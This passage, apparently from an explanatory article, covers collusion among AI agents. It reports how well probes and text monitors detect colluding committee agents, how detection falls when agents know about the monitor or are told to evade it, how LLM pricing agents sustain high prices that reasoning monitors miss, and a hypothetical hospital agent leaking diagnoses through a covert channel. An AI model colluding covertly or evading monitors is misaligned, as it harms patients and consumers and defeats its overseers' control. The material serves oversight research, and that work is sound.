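| Qwen3-14B as a judge | 10% |
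| Fine-tuned language model as a text classifier | 18% |
| Word-frequency text classifier | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained on colluders and many kinds of innocent agent | 86% |

Checking whether anyone had voted for the target identified successful collusion almost perfectly after the vote, but caught nothing before it. A hospital that wants to stop a leak needs to know how well a test detects collusion beforehand.

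The text monitors did badly mainly because the public messages contained little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best monitor they could from every member's stated position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. However, most of the silent attempts failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent. These colluders usually had to argue in public to change the result, whereas a booking agent doesn't have to persuade anyone to get a diagnosis.

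More complete records helped even a crude monitor. A word-frequency classifier that read the agents' instructions and private messages caught 49% of collusion attempts, compared with 20% for one that read their public messages. Both figures come from unusually easy cases, in which someone had written down the colluders' plan in plain language.

### What the best probe detects

The 86% result is less impressive than it looks. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same instructions but refused to collude. The best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly when the instructions were in the model's input text. When the researchers removed the instructions, the probe's chance of ranking a random colluder above a random refuser fell to 61%; guessing would give 50%. The probe had mostly learned to detect the instructions and the note saying that an agent had declined.

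A probe trained on agents that all received the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to collude can't identify colluders by differences in their prompts. It kept a ranking score of 73% with the instructions removed, so the activations contain some information about the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate it missed more than half of all collusion attempts, and more training examples didn't help.

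Some agents may have a collusive goal without being instructed to collude. To test the probes on such agents, the researchers trained a collusive goal into the model's weights. Both probes ranked these agents well above innocent ones, but their existing alarm thresholds worked poorly. The probe that detects instructions flagged every colluding committee, but also 21% to 28% of innocent ones. The other probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of colluding committees.

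Telling agents about the monitor made collusion harder to detect. With the same probe and threshold, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when the agents were told a monitor was reading their messages and internal states. It fell to 55% when the colluders were also instructed to evade the monitor. False alarms almost disappeared at the same time, and lowering the threshold restored much of the lost detection. Agents trained to beat the probe, rather than just instructed to, might evade it more often.

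The hospital could use a probe on its own records agent if that agent ran on an open-weight model, but it could not access the internal states of the outside company's booking agent. Probes can also miss collusion. In another set of runs, where agents colluded openly without instructions, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-based classifier scored 89%.

### Pricing agents that know they are watched

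Firms can collude without exchanging messages, because each can see the other's prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studied this with two agents selling competing products. Each used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. They set prices for 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price of $1.47. A monopolist would have charged $1.93.

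The study measures collusion by profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit level and 1 at the monopoly level. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals from 20 runs.

| Condition | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Told that their behaviour is monitored | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Told that their thoughts are monitored | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Told that both are monitored | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
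| 15% random variation in demand | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| 35% random variation in demand | 0.45 ± 0.16 |
| 50% random variation in demand | 0.46 ± 0.14 |

The average gain was more than a third lower when the agents were told that the government was monitoring their behaviour, but the margins of error overlap so much that the true effect could be zero. Telling them it was monitoring their thoughts made no difference. When another copy of the model could fine the firms, the gain was 0.39, also close to the original gain.

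GPT-5.4, a newer model, had a profit gain of 0.20 with the standard instructions and 0.00 when told to avoid collusion. Given the same instruction, the DeepSeek agents raised their average price to $1.90 and earned less. Results from one small model are therefore a poor guide to how other models respond to rules or to warnings about monitoring.

Reading the agents' reasoning didn't reveal the collusion either. The researchers altered the DeepSeek agents' internal states to make them price more or less competitively. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a language model reading the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Six other models did no better overall. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also concludes that monitoring the written reasoning of pricing agents cannot detect their collusion.

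A paraphraser would be useless here because the signal is the price and there are no messages to rewrite. The price can't be hidden either, because customers need to see it. Coarsening the prices might help, as it did to some extent in the spectrum auctions, but the agents would still have to choose among the remaining prices.

### The few experiments that vary noise

Few studies of language-model agents vary the noise, the length of messages or how much the agents can observe, so there is little direct evidence on how small a signal the agents need to collude. The demand experiments in the table are an exception. In them, the agents colluded about as much at every noise level. With a second kind of noise, which built up over time, the gains were 0.51 to 0.55, again with wide margins.

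This result is weaker evidence about covert signalling than it might appear. The noise changed how much each agent sold, but each agent's market data still listed the competitor's exact price, so neither had to guess whether the other had undercut it. A stricter test would hide or blur the competitor's price without adding noise to demand.

Studies of Q-learning agents come closer to that test. According to *Faithful yet Collusive*, Calvano and colleagues found in 2021 that such agents still learned to collude when they could observe their rivals only imperfectly. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes work by Dou and colleagues in which Q-learning traders colluded under both low and higher noise. With little noise, they punished rivals that stopped colluding. With more noise, they could no longer do this, but a bias in how they learned still kept them from competing fully.

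The number of agents had a clearer effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient language-model agents raised prices 36% above the competitive level, while four raised them 11% and five raised them 3%.

### Price wars in a noisy market

Economists have studied collusion under noise for much longer, usually among firms that can each gain by cheating on the others. A cartel keeps prices high by restricting output, and a member cheats by secretly selling more. The others have to notice this and make it unprofitable.

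*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period, then resume colluding.

In the model nobody ever cheats, and the firms know this, so they know that every price war began with weak demand. They fight it anyway. If they ignored low prices, each of them could cheat safely, and the cartel would collapse. For cheating to be unprofitable, it has to satisfy

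$$\text{gain from cheating} \le \text{rise in the chance of a price war} \times \text{cost of a price war}$$

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, in which each normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war and each war lasts ten weeks. There is about one war a year, and the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars. Green and Porter say these values are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

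An example with invented profits shows the effect of more noise. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week in the cartel, 5 in a price war, and 14 in a week when it cheats. Average profit over the whole cycle is 9, so a ten-week war costs each firm 40. Cheating gains a firm 4, so to deter it, cheating must raise the chance of a war by at least 10 percentage points, from 2.5% to 12.5%. If the price noise follows a bell curve, cheating must therefore lower the price by at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

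If the noise doubles and the cartel lowers the trigger so that weeks without cheating still start a price war 2.5% of the time, cheating raises that chance only to about 6%. To deter cheating, the cartel then needs price wars of about 54 weeks instead of ten. Average profit falls from 9 to about 7.1, and with enough noise the cartel is no longer worth running. This calculation leaves out the firms' impatience, which would make things worse for them.

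Noise can also make a cartel easier for outsiders to detect. If the firms could see each other perfectly, the threat of a price war would be enough to deter cheating, and an observer would see only steady high prices. With noise, the cartel has to carry out the threat from time to time, so prices repeatedly drop suddenly and then recover. Green and Porter showed that these episodes, which economists had often taken as signs of a failing cartel, can be part of a working one, and that a statistician can use them to test for collusion.

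### Cartels that share less information

Several real cartels deliberately limited what their members knew about one another's sales. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes graphite producers who passed a calculator around the table. Each secretly added its own sales, so everyone learned the total without seeing a rival's figure. Cartels in plasterboard, copper tubes and plastics sent their sales figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal, so complying with the law wasn't their reason for sharing less.

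Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this by separating three effects of better information. Better information favours collusion by making cheating easier to detect and by helping the cartel adjust its prices to the market. But it also helps each member cheat more profitably, which can break up the cartel.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's main model, firms divide a market into territories and stay out of each other's. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its territory, and needs to know only its own local demand to set the best price. More information about rivals therefore doesn't help the cartel, but a potential cheat can use it to see what prices they are charging and so exactly how far to undercut them. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that firms with this extra information must put more weight on future profits to sustain the cartel.

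In one of their examples, demand in each territory is either high or low. A firm that can't tell which must choose between a low price, which always wins the customers but earns less from each, and a high price, which wins them only half the time. With the parameters they use for a figure, and demand that stays the same from one period to the next 90% of the time, the better of these prices earns an average of 1.07 per invaded territory. A firm that knows its rivals' past sales can choose the right price each time and earns 1.35, about 26% more.

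*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring that used the same principle. When the ring was worried about cheating, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who tried to undercut the winner might misjudge the amount and lose anyway.

The result depends on how well the firms can detect cheating. If a firm can't always tell that a rival has entered its territory, hiding information helps the cartel but also makes cheating harder to detect, and Sugaya and Wolitzky find that an intermediate amount of information can be best for collusion. If all the firms receive the same public signals and act only on those, better information never hurts them, because they can always agree to act as if the signals were less precise. When the information is private, no firm can be sure that another will ignore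 it.

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models a pricing algorithm that serves competing firms, observes demand or costs, and chooses what to tell them. The policy that maximises their collusive profit discloses the state of the market up to a cut-off and reports all states above it as the same, so coarsening the information helps the firms collude.

### Shared and conflicting interests

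Noise between colluders can therefore help or hinder them, depending on whether they have reason to cheat each other. The records agent and the booking agent, as described so far, both want the diagnosis to get through, and neither gains by misleading the other. A clearer message can't hurt them, because they could agree to ignore the extra detail if they did better without it.

Suppose instead that the booking company pays for each diagnosis, and that the records agent would rather collect the payment without risking a true answer. The booking agent then has to work out whether a wrong answer came from the paraphraser or from a dishonest partner. Noise makes that harder, as it does for Green and Porter's firms, and could end the arrangement even if the channel could still carry the diagnosis.

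Privacy helps colluders when information about each other would show them how to profit from cheating. Competing pricing agents could easily be in that position. A regulator that blurred their view of each other's prices would make cheating harder to punish, but might also remove the temptation to cheat. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the agents can detect cheating without clear price data.
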